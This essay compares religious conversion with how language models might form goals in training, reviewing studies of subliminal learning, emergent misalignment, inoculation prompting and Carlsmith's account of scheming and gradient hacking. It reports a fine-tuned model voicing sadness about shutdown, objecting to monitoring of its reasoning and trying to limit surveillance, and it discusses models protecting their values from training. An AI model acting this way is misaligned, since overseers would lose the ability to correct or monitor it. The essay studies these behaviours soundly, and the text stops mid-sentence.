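The number has the same weakness as the 82 percent of Buddhist converts with a friend in the movement. Similar models with similar tasks may act alike because they started alike, just as two copies of a chess program may choose the same move without any contact. To measure the influence of the messages, researchers would need a matching set of agents that couldn't communicate. About 500 agents in the same population didn't take part. METR judged that the main motive was to find out how the evaluation scored the agents, which looks more like a shared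 approach to an assigned task than a new purpose.

In both cases, the influence came through text that the agents were reading. This in-context influence is deeply different from the influence of a human group. By the time a recruit goes home from an evening with the Unification Church, the evening has altered the recruit's brain, at least slightly. A naming-game agent's weights don't change during the game, so if the researchers delete its record and start again, it has no trace of the convention, and a new population may settle on a different name.

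One way such influence can outlast a conversation is through notes that the system saves to a memory and places in later conversations. An agent could then keep a group's opinions for weeks, with other agents reinforcing them daily, while its weights stayed fixed. Deleting the notes would remove the influence at once, and there is no equivalent for a human convert. But developers who tested only a checkpoint would miss the change, because it would be in the notes.

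In the second route, developers use the agents' conversations as training data. Gradient steps then adjust the weights, and the influence can appear in conversations that contain no trace of the group. Only this route resembles the fine-tuning experiments, and it requires a person or an automated system to collect the text and train on it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model trained on another model's output can also pick up traits that the output doesn't appear to contain. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) began with a "teacher", a copy of the small model GPT-4.1 nano instructed to love owls. They had it write sequences of numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12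 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

The effect also occurred with a more serious trait. The researchers made a teacher misaligned by training it on insecure code, then removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions almost 10 percent of the time. The original model never did, and students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1 percent of the time.

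The explanation lies in the weights that teacher and student start from. Suppose both begin with the same weights, and a small change Δ then turns one of them into the teacher. For any input x, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) describes how strongly the output responds to each weight. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. To see how far this movement agrees with the teacher's own change, take the dot product of the two:

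Δ · J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = |J(x)Δ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher's change and generally moves it closer. This holds whatever the input is about, which is why a student trained on a teacher's number sequences can pick up the teacher's liking for owls. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, as the result predicts.

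The teacher's numbers passed on the trait when a model was trained on them, but not when researchers put them in its prompt. A person couldn't acquire a friend's faith by copying out numbers the friend had written, so this kind of transmission has no obvious human counterpart. It also needs no persuasion, approval or attachment.

Subliminal learning could therefore spread a disposition among related models, and people reading the data probably wouldn't notice. In these experiments, the students picked up a favourite animal or a tendency to give harmful answers from a teacher that already had the trait, so the results don't show a group of models forming a goal that none of them had before.

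## Does a model have a self-narrative that training could rewrite?

Social groups also teach recruits how to talk about their lives. A self-narrative is the story a person tells about who they were, what changed and who they are now. The psychologist Dan McAdams calls the life story that a person holds in mind and keeps revising "narrative identity", and argues that it gives their life a sense of unity and purpose. If conversion works partly by rewriting this story, a network could convert in the same way only if it had something like a story.

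### How converts retell their lives

Snow and Machalek (1983), in *The Convert as a Social Type*, proposed that researchers identify converts by how they talk and reason, since people can join a group and attend its rituals without taking on its outlook. They drew mainly on Snow's fieldwork in Nichiren Shoshu, the Buddhist movement whose recruiting he had also studied. Four habits set converts apart from other members:

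1. They retell their past as a mistake. A sixteen-year-old said that before she joined, "I was really a bum." A couple who had thought themselves happily married decided that barriers had stood between them all along.
2. They explain everything by one scheme, which Snow and Machalek call a master attribution scheme. A man who used to blame other people for losing one job after another now blamed only himself and his karma.
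3. They reject comparisons. When a newcomer likened the movement's recruiting to Christian witnessing, a member of several years insisted that the two were different.
4. They act as converts in every situation. A tennis player reported feeling, at two recent tournaments, as if the matches were for world peace.

Playing tennis for world peace comes closest to goal reorganization, because a single aim now governs an activity that used to have its own aim. Political converts talk in much the same way. The novelist Arthur Koestler, who became a communist in 1931, later recalled that the whole universe fell into a pattern like a jigsaw puzzle after he read some Marxist theory. This sounds like a firsthand account of sudden value systematization, so it matters how far we can trust such stories.

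The habits also vary in strength. In *Conversion, Personal Identity, Life History*, Bögre looked for all four among Krishna monks and other followers, and doubts that conversion changes every follower to the same degree.

### Does the story cause the change?

Snow and Machalek mostly treat converts' new way of talking as a symptom of conversion. They distrust what converts say about its causes, since some unknowingly add events that never happened. The Dutch converts changed their habits before they called themselves Christians, so the conversion story seems to come after the change in behavior. The American students who had no dramatic turning point to describe remembered improving about as much as those who did, so having one seems to add little.

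But a story can affect what happens after someone starts telling it. Snow and Machalek note that a public testimony may tie the speaker to the group, because listeners then treat the speaker as a believer and expect them to remain one. The master attribution scheme also affects later decisions. For example, someone who blames a setback on karma rather than an unfair boss might chant for an extra hour instead of looking for another job.

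Telling the story is presumably not enough by itself. During his fieldwork, Snow had to give testimonies at recruitment meetings when members called on him, but he evidently did not convert. The eighteenth-century preacher George Whitefield left his listeners to themselves after their awakening, while John Wesley organized his into societies. Late in life, Whitefield called his followers "a rope of sand" and conceded that Wesley had been wiser.

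The two views are compatible, since a story can be bad evidence about how a change began and still help to keep it going. To measure the effect of telling the story, researchers could ask a random half of new members to give testimonies and compare how many in each half still belonged five years later. Few religious groups would agree to this, but researchers can easily do something similar with a language model by writing a self-description, training the model on it, and seeing what else changes.

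### What a model has to work with

A convert retells a past that they remember, but a chat model normally has no such past to retell. Training adjusts its weights without leaving a record that it can consult, so the GPT-4o trained on thousands of wrong answers about cars had no memory of them. It also couldn't compare itself with the earlier GPT-4o, whose weights remained in a separate file. Each conversation starts without any knowledge of the others, and a popular model runs as many copies at once, which may be doing unrelated tasks.

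When models talk about a past, they often describe one that only a human could have had. Marks and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook, and that a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. They attribute such claims to the human lives described in pre-training text. Converts also invent details, but they add them to a life they actually lived.

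Some agents have a lasting memory in the form of saved notes, which weakens some of these differences. If a developer retrained the model and kept the notes, the new version could read what the old one had done and make a crude comparison with its own behaviour. But the notes wouldn't mention the retraining unless someone added it, and two copies with separate notes would have separate histories.

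Some agents have a written account of who they are. *Consciousness Cluster* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes SOUL.md, a template from the agent program OpenClaw that includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." This is literally a self-narrative, but it came from a template, and anyone with access to the file can change it in a minute.

### Teaching a model about itself

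In 2023 Berglund and colleagues trained a language model on many rewordings of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no examples of it doing so. Marks and colleagues describe this experiment and a 2025 successor, in which Hua and colleagues trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program uses) to its Python code only during evaluations. After this training, the model added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

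In both cases the model came to behave as described. It could presumably already write German and type hints, so the description affected when it used those abilities. A person might start giving to charity after hearing often enough that their family is generous, but hearing that their family speaks German wouldn't teach them the language.

Owain Evans, whose group discovered emergent misalignment, described an experiment in a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. His team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical details that together fitted Adolf Hitler, such as a favourite soup and a favourite composer. The training data left out politics, but the model began to give its name as Adolf Hitler, identify Hitler's mother as its own, and talk about reclaiming territory for Germany.

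This result fits the idea that training selects a persona better than the idea that the model reconsidered its own life. A life story came first and a set of stated aims came with it, as one would expect if the story drives the change. But the model did not reinterpret its own past. The details identified a man whose aims it had already learned about in pre-training, and the same method worked with American presidents.

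### Stories about AI in general

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model also learns how to behave from text about other AI systems. They pre-trained four versions of a fairly small model, varying only the text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult situations and chose well (for one version) or badly (for the other).

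The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of scenarios but not those in the second.

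| Text about AI in pre-training | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect and the bad examples a small one, and only the effect of the good examples carried over to new situations. Part of the difference remained after all four models went through identical post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples then chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model that had read ordinary text.

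The timing of the documents made little difference. When the researchers added good examples only in the last 1 percent of the training before post-training, the finished model chose badly about 15 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when the good examples appeared throughout. A large shift in a model's dispositions evidently doesn't require long exposure to such examples.

However, models don't always take on the behavior described in their training text. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Training on examples of good AI behavior also failed to protect models from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once. They tested it by asking it to pick between two written options, which measures the action the model predicts an AI assistant would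 choose, not whether the model would carry out a long plan.

The documents influenced the model more like stories a child hears about people like themselves than like a convert's testimony. They described what AI systems do without giving the model a past to reject.

### Describing a trained tendency

Training can also change what a model writes about itself. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to behave differently when a hidden trigger appeared. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models agreed with the statement that their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message. The models could describe this tendency even though training had shown it to them only through examples.

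According to *the state of ai consciousness research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic studied models' internal states by inserting the activations for a concept into a model while it was running. The model sometimes reported an injected thought before it had written anything about the concept.

Such reports suggest that what models write about themselves isn't always borrowed from human lives, but they describe only a present tendency or state. Converts often say "I used to think this, and now I know that". These models didn't describe what they were like before, and even a model that correctly stated that it had a trigger didn't say that it once had none.

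### Models that claim to be conscious

GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned it on 600 short examples in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings while still describing itself as an AI. They then tested 20 preferences that the examples did not mention.

Several of these changed. The model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and asked for lasting memory and more independence. It also claimed to deserve moral consideration. Its wishes about red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and about having a body showed no clear change. The effect was weaker in two other models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

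Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a new identity rearranging a system's aims, because a single claim about the model's nature led to a group of preferences that fit it. Some of these preferences affected its behaviour. When a simulated colleague invited it to contribute to a proposal for analysing the reasoning of AI systems, it sometimes added clauses to limit the surveillance. But it did this openly, kept helping with tasks it said it disliked, and acted on its preferences only when the researchers invited it to in their prompts. Most of the tests recorded only what the model said it wanted.

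A reader of the post suggested that the model is only completing a familiar character. People widely believe that conscious beings deserve moral consideration, so a model that has learned from human writing would connect the two, and wishes for privacy and survival would follow. One result favours this explanation. When the researchers simply instructed the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, its preferences generally moved in the same directions as after fine-tuning, but much further.

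The training examples might also have changed the model because they were so unlike its usual answers. Chua agrees that more evidence on this would be useful. He adds that new examples would have to avoid mentioning feelings about shutdown, since they would otherwise teach the model the preferences the experiment was meant to test for.

*When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports a similar change in five small models that were rewarded in training for expressing feelings. When asked whether it was anxious that its existence would end, one model said it was and called awareness of mortality "a fundamental part of being human". Yet when these models were asked whether they were human, they answered that they were AI. The study also trained the same models in the opposite direction, to sound more machine-like, and the differences in skill between the two versions were mostly small. So training can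 greatly change how a model talks about itself while leaving most of its abilities much the same.

This doesn't settle whether a model trained to claim consciousness treats that claim as true. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) examined the opposite claim by asking several openly available models whether they were sentient. It compared their answers with the outputs of classifiers that estimate, from a model's activations, whether it treats a statement as true. The models denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no sign that these denials were lies. Running the same test on models trained to claim consciousness could help distinguish a changed self-description from a performance.

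### Changing what an act means

Inoculation prompting provides the clearest evidence that the meaning of a training example matters. Tan and colleagues add an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the training data, fine-tune the model as usual, and then test it without the instruction.

In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, and it learned both traits. When they began every training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model still learned to write in capitals but answered later questions in English.

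They then tried three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The first contained insecure code, the second contained cheating on tasks, and the third contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples almost eliminated the broad misalignment, although the model still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

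The inoculation prompt had to describe the unwanted trait. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a nearly identical one that didn't mention them failed. In another test, the researchers first taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. A prompt that relied on such an association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

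Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. The arithmetic of a gradient step shows why this could work. If we treat a whole answer as a single choice to which the model gives probability p, the loss is −ln(p), and its slope with respect to the answer's score (the number the network turns into a probability) is p − 1. The step therefore raises the score in proportion to 1 − p, which shrinks as the answer becomes less surprising.

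Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes insecure code 5 percent of the time by default and 80 percent of the time after the instruction. The force, which is one minus that probability, is 0.95 without the instruction and 0.20 with it, so the same bad code changes the model with about a fifth of the force. Part of that remaining force can also go into making the model follow the instruction more closely, which has less effect once the instruction is gone.

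This resembles how people react to their own acts. A nurse who hurts a child while giving a vaccine doesn't conclude that she is cruel, but someone who hurt a child for fun might. Snow and Machalek distinguish between causes that people find in a person's character and causes that they find in the situation. When a user asks for insecure code to show a class, the reason for writing it is similarly in the situation.

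The comparison breaks down with the instruction that worked so well. If an employer told a young man every morning that he was evil and then had him cheat customers, he would probably become worse, and he certainly wouldn't become decent when the employer stopped saying it. For the network, the word "evil" in the instruction accounts for the bad answers, so they stop when the instruction is removed. The method doesn't depend on a conscience or even a moral question, since it works just as well when the trait being trained is speaking Spanish.

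Another difference is that people can reinterpret an act years later, as converts do when they decide that their old lives were empty. A finished model has no memory of its training examples to reinterpret, so the instruction has to accompany the example during training.

The protection is also incomplete. Telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" can still bring out broad misalignment, though this prompt doesn't ask for it and never appeared in the training. Tan and colleagues can't explain why. Evans told Qureshi that misalignment often returned in his team's inoculated models when prompts resembled the original training, as it did in models retrained on good data.

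### How firmly a model stays the Assistant

Identity can also mean something simpler than a life story, such as which character someone takes themselves to be. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of identity inside three openly available models. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average activations in each. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the model's default Assistant. The researchers then subtracted the average for all the roles from the Assistant's average and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

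Pushing the activations away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen was playing an economist, it normally said that Alibaba had developed it. After a push, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

The direction seems to exist before post-training. When the researchers added it to two models that had only been pre-trained, the models more often completed "My job is to" with the work of therapists and consultants, and less often with a religious purpose. At that stage the direction apparently represented helpful people, and became associated with being an AI only later.

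Conversations can move a model along this axis without changing its weights. In conversations of up to 15 exchanges, the models stayed close to the Assistant when discussing coding and writing, but moved away during emotional conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Models far from the Assistant were more likely to answer a harmful request, though many of the other characters were harmless.

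This drift mostly depended on what the user had just written, although it might look like the start of a conversion. The content of the latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position, although that message is itself partly a response to the earlier conversation.

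They could also hold a model in place by correcting its activations, h, at several layers:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the unit vector along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model is at 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and moves the model back to 5. If the model is above 5, nothing changes. With this limit, the models gave nearly 60 percent fewer harmful answers to prompts that impose a dangerous character, and their scores on tests of ability did not fall.

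The tennis player kept a convert's identity on the court, where nothing called for it. A model's identity as the Assistant depends much more on context, and Lu and colleagues say post-training only loosely tethers the model to it. That loose attachment might make a change of character easier to produce, but it would also make a new character less likely to last.

A self-description can therefore steer a model, but in every case the description came from people or from the training data. No experiment here shows a model reinterpreting its past conduct and reordering its goals to fit. An agent that could read years of its own notes and edit its own SOUL.md would have what it needs to try this.

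## Who does the reorganizing, the person or the training process?

In the experiments on self-description, people wrote the model's new story or chose the text it came from. Human converts do some of this writing and choosing themselves, and researchers have long disagreed about how much.

James Richardson, a sociologist who took part in the dispute, sets out the two sides in *Conversion*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. Early researchers assumed that people turned to religion to make up for some deprivation or trauma. They treated the convert almost as an object acted on by internal or external forces. Some writers later combined this view with studies of re-education in communist China, American prisoners of war in Korea and Stalin's purge trials. The result was the brainwashing theory, which held that leaders of new religions used powerful psychological techniques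 on nearly helpless young people.

Other researchers studied how people joined these groups and described converts as much more active. Recruits weighed alternatives, sometimes systematically, and negotiated over what they would have to do and believe as members. On this view, a convert is a seeker who chooses whom to spend time with, tries out the role of a member and decides whether to keep it. By 1978 Lofland was urging students to examine "how people go about converting themselves".

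Richardson's *The active vs. passive convert* (1985) presented the disagreement as a conflict between two paradigms. Kilbourne and Richardson's *Paradigm Conflict, Types of Conversion, and Conversion Theories* (1989) added the separate question of whether the change happens within a person or between people. For example, an active convert might study scripture alone or bargain with a congregation.

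Richardson favours the active view, so his account isn't neutral, but the case against the brainwashing theory is good. People do refuse demanding groups, as the newly married student did when he left the Unification Church in tears. Tests of Lofland and Stark's seven conditions also cast most doubt on those describing a recruit's existing troubles. Still, a convert who reports a free decision may be wrong about what caused it, and people can make decisions under heavy pressure.

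These researchers came to reject the idea that converts are passive. A passive convert would be a fairly good model for a network in training, since something external reshapes both. But if converts do much of the reorganizing themselves, by comparing, bargaining and refusing, then an ordinary gradient step lacks part of what produces the change in people.

### What a gradient step can change

As a formula, a gradient step is:

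θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

θₜ is the full list of weights before step t, and θₜ₊₁ is the list after it. The loss, L, is a single number that measures how badly the model did on the current training examples. ∇L lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the size of the step. Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss. In reinforcement learning, a quantity based on the grader's scores replaces the loss.

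The model's aims don't appear in this formula and affect the step only through the model's outputs on the training examples. If a change to the weights would alter the aims but none of those outputs, the slope in that direction is zero, so the step doesn't make the change.

A network with only two weights, a and b, can illustrate this. Its task is to rate how useful answers are. For each answer it receives two numbers, u for usefulness and p for how much the answer will please the user, and its rating is au + bp. The loss is the squared difference between the rating and u. In training, p happens to be twice u for every answer, so the rating equals (a + 2b)u, which is correct whenever a + 2b = 1. The table shows three settings that meet this condition.

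| What the network rates | a | b | Training loss | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pleasing the user only | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A blend of the two | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 |

All three settings have a perfect score and zero slopes, so training would leave the network at whichever one it reached. They differ outside training. Suppose the network has to choose between a useful answer that pleases nobody (u = 1, p = 0) and empty flattery (u = 0, p = 2). It chooses the useful answer with the first setting and the flattery with either of the others.

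Adding a small penalty on weight size to the loss, λ(a² + b²) with λ set to about 0.001, breaks the tie. Rating answers by how much they please incurs a quarter of the penalty for rating them by usefulness, because p is the larger number and needs a smaller weight. A network that began with usefulness alone would move along the line of near-perfect scores towards the blend, which has the lowest penalty. Its weights would change slowly and smoothly, since only the penalty drives them. But its choice would switch suddenly from the useful answer to the flattery, as a fell below 0.5 and b rose above 0.25.

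This squared penalty produced a mixture of goals. A penalty on the unsquared sizes of the weights would have favoured a single goal, pleasing, because it comes to 0.5 for pleasing, 0.6 for the blend and 1 for usefulness. In deeper networks, where weights multiply one another, a squared penalty can act like an unsquared one. So pressure towards small weights may produce either a single goal or a mixture, depending on the form of the penalty and the depth of the network.

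Something like the tie also occurs in real models. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four fairly small models, first by fine-tuning on example answers, then by preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to write the preferred kind. They saved checkpoints throughout and asked each one 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. They used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the issue.

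Preference optimization usually changed the stances set by fine-tuning very little. Across three topics and three training methods on a standard dataset, the probability of a given stance moved by at most 0.27, and usually by much less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets express nearly the same values, so comparing them provides very little signal for changing a model's stances. When they built a dataset in which the two answers differed in values, preference optimization could change the models' stances.

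### How separate habits might merge

Of these accounts, Ngo's value systematization is the closest to conversion. *Value systematization* sums it up as "grokking values" and describes a balance between simplicity, which favours one broad value over several narrow ones, and conservatism, which preserves existing values. Weight decay pushes towards simplicity, while small gradient steps favour conservatism.

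A merger of this kind might barely change the model's behavior at first. A model that valued honesty for its own sake could come to value it as a means to influence, and stay honest until lying gained it more influence. Ngo thinks this could happen fairly continuously, so his account doesn't need an abrupt change. He also describes the reverse, which he calls value concretization. If a model that wanted resources in general were trained only in settings where money was available, wanting money alone would earn the same score, and the broader value might disappear.

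A reader of the essay objected that Ngo's human examples come from people doing moral philosophy, which has little to do with a blind training algorithm. The reader also asked why anyone who values three things would choose to care about a fourth instead. Ngo replied that separate values often give no clear answer when they conflict, so a capable mind would have a reason to reorganize them. For example, a person's rules may permit pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley onto someone but forbid pushing someone in front of it.

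That seems right for an agent that reasons about its values, and the utilitarians in Ngo's essay are active converts in Richardson's sense. But it doesn't explain why gradient descent would make a network's values tidier. For that to happen, the tidier values would also have to lower the loss or the penalty on the weights.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) gives Ngo some support, since it concludes that language models form coherent value systems that grow stronger with scale. But comparing larger and smaller models doesn't show when coherence arose during training, or how quickly. Coherent preferences also needn't amount to a single goal, since someone who always puts family before work and work before sport has coherent preferences but cares about all three.

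Bhatia and colleagues saved checkpoints that do show expressed values can change fast. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9 percent of the training. When they instead fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial tasks, that probability hardly rose, but the probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15. Because the result followed the dataset so closely, imitation is a better explanation than a merger of the model's earlier values.

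Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* describes three ways a model could come to care about results beyond the episode, the period over which training rewards it. A long-range goal might arise before the model understands that it is in training, and survive because pursuing it happens to earn good scores. It might arise in the same way after the model understands this. Or training might create the goal because a model with such a goal would try hard to score well.

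None of these paths needs an abrupt change. The last even requires gradual change, because gradient descent can turn a model into a schemer only through tiny changes that each improve the score. A model one percent of the way to scheming may gain nothing from it. Carlsmith calls this a serious objection but doesn't think it's decisive, since similar intuitions once suggested that eyes couldn't evolve. He also expects scheming to carry a disadvantage, because a schemer must put effort into working out when to cooperate and when to defect.

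The work on value drifts fits one part of Carlsmith's account. The models acquired their stances early and mostly kept them, because later training put little pressure on them to change. A long-range goal could persist in the same way if it never lowered the training score. But a stance on immigration is very different from a plan to gain power, and the experiments didn't test for such a plan.

Shard theory, a proposal by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, started as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the AI safety research centre CHAI, defines a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard. For example, when a friend's smile is rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the idea of telling a joke. Repeated rewards build a shard that favours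 spending time with friends.

A network made of shards would be a collection of habits that each depend on context, much like the GPT-4o that misbehaved mainly when prompts resembled its old coding task. These habits might still consolidate. The forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* lists "agentic shards will seize power" among the theory's claims, meaning that influences able to plan ahead will come to dominate the others. For example, if a person's concern for health keeps them away from the sweet shop, their liking for sweets goes unrewarded and slowly weakens, without any need for a sudden change.

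This mechanism works only if the agent can choose its own situations. A convert can do that by leaving old drinking companions for a prayer group. During fine-tuning on fixed examples, the developer decides what comes next, so a model cannot weaken a habit by avoiding the situations that trigger it. Reinforcement learning on long tasks gives the model a little more control, because its early actions affect what it encounters later.

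One participant in the forum discussion thinks shard theory describes current language models well but expects it to fail at "phase shifts" as models become more intelligent and reflective. After such a shift, a model might pursue whichever goal or set of goals had won out over the others. Of these accounts, this one comes closest to predicting a sudden reorganization, but it is based on the participant's reasoning about future systems, not on measurements.

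Some writers argue instead that the goals of very capable systems will be nearly arbitrary. Once such a system knows it is in training, it has a reason to score as well as it can, whatever it wants, because otherwise training will change it. A model that wants paperclips and one that wants people to be happy would give the same answers and earn the same scores. This is the same tie as in the two-weight network, on a much larger scale, and the loss again has no slope in any direction that changes only the goal.

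But it doesn't follow that the goal is arbitrary. If nothing puts pressure on a goal, it should stay where earlier training left it, when the model was still too weak to fake anything. In the value-drift experiments, stances that preference optimization hardly tested mostly stayed near where fine-tuning had set them. But those models were probably too weak to play along with training on purpose, so the experiments are only partial evidence.

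Defenders of the argument reply that training keeps rebuilding the system as its abilities improve, and that each more capable version may store a different goal in a different part of the weights. Goals could then change several times during training. But each new goal could still grow gradually before it showed in behaviour, as the general method did in grokking.

### Pressure after the change

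After a network acquires a new goal during training, the training process keeps adjusting it. Carlsmith imagines stacking bricks in the desert for a million years in return for a huge sum to give to charity, while a machine continually adjusts all his neurons to make him better at stacking bricks. He might well come out obsessed with bricks, or at least with very different preferences about which charities to support.

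A schemer's goal would face the same risk, even if the schemer was scoring well in order to protect it. Carlsmith also credits the researcher Katja Grace with the objection that such a goal could "float around". If many different goals would lead the model to behave identically in training, its score wouldn't keep its goal fixed, and other pressures, such as a penalty on weight size, could replace that goal with another.

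No outside optimizer keeps calculating how each of a convert's synapses should change and then adjusting them, as training does with a network's weights.

Groups and habits correct converts too. Members of a congregation notice when a convert misses a service, and praying one morning makes it easier to pray the next. But members see only a little of a convert's life, and the convert can argue with them, hide things or leave. A gradient step changes the model's weights directly, whether or not the model would have agreed to it.

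This pressure removes an unwanted goal only when the goal lowers the score. In the two-weight network, training didn't remove the preference for flattery because no example penalized it. Adding one kind of example, a useful but unwelcome answer (u = 1, p = 0), would change that. The network that rated only how pleasing an answer was would rate this one 0 when the correct rating is 1. The resulting gradient step would raise a, and the original examples would then push b down. Only a = 1 and b = 0, which rates usefulness alone, fits both kinds of example.

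Researchers have observed models acting to protect their existing values during training, and where such efforts succeed they would weaken this correction.

### When a model reasons about its own values

A model that reasons about what it values is more like an active convert. Some current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and Ngo suggests that gradient descent could distil this kind of thinking into the weights.

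Suppose a user asks a model whether their novel is any good, and the model has learned to be kind and honest but not which should come first. In its reasoning, it decides that both matter because they serve the user's long-term interests, and it writes a frank but gentle review. If the grader scores the review highly, the next gradient step makes both the reasoning and the review more likely. After many such cases, the model might start from the user's long-term interests and treat kindness and honesty as means to them.

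The model would then do some of what a convert does, comparing its values and proposing a new order for them. But the grader's scores would still determine which proposals lasted, so a bad argument that led to a popular answer would be reinforced just like a good one. Ngo adds that if developers rewarded models for accurately describing their intentions before a task, the models might come to favour intentions that are quick to describe and justify.

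A model might also reason about its values in order to have its conclusions trained into its weights. Ngo counts this as a form of gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training. Carlsmith thinks gradient hacking would be quite difficult, especially for models only somewhat more capable than people. Ngo agrees that value systematization as a whole is very speculative.

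How suddenly such a change appeared would depend on where the model's conclusion was stored. Reinforcement would usually build it into the weights over many steps. Developers could test checkpoints along the way and read the model's reasoning, although written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reaches its answers. An agent that saved the conclusion in its notes could act on it as soon as the next conversation, much as a person might think something through at night and act on it in the morning.

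## How much should the human record move an estimate for models?

Most accounts of how a network's habits might merge don't require the merger to be abrupt, and no experiment described so far was designed to test for that. So anyone who expects abrupt mergers is relying partly on the human cases. How much support those cases provide depends on the exact claim.

The hypothesis is that, over a short stretch of training, a model comes to pursue one long-range goal across situations. That stretch could be 1 percent of the training steps. Any figure is somewhat arbitrary, but the change should be quick enough to happen between two of the developer's tests. A long-range goal concerns results that come after the current task has ended. A model pursues such a goal across situations if it works towards it unasked in many kinds of task, even when that makes the task harder.

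A model that acquired such a goal gradually throughout its training wouldn't fit the hypothesis, even if it were dangerous. The GPT-4o model that recommended robbing a bank wouldn't fit either, because it showed a change of character rather than a lasting aim. Carlsmith's 25 percent estimate can't serve as a starting point because it covers scheming by any route.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an estimate. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9:

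odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

H is the hypothesis about models, and E is the human record, including the people who seem to have changed their goals suddenly. The likelihood ratio is the probability of E if H is true divided by the probability of E if H is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged.

Suppose someone starts at 10 percent. That figure is only an illustration, since nobody has the data to calculate a real one.

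| Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 to 9 | about 11% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 9 | about 14% |
| 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |

A ratio of 3 is hard to justify because human conversion would be quite probable even if models never formed goals abruptly. People converted long before anyone built a neural network, and friends, congregations and the fear of death would have influenced them however networks turn out to behave. Since P(E | H) can't be more than 1, the ratio can't be more than 1 divided by P(E | not H). If P(E | not H) is 90 percent, the ratio is at most 1.11. For the ratio to reach 3, P(E | not H) would have to be one in three or less.

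### What people and networks might share

The ratio can exceed 1 if the same mechanism might produce abrupt changes in both people and networks. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that they share one. If they do, suppose the chance that a model forms a goal abruptly is 40 percent. If they don't, the human record is irrelevant and the estimate stays at 10 percent. The new estimate is:

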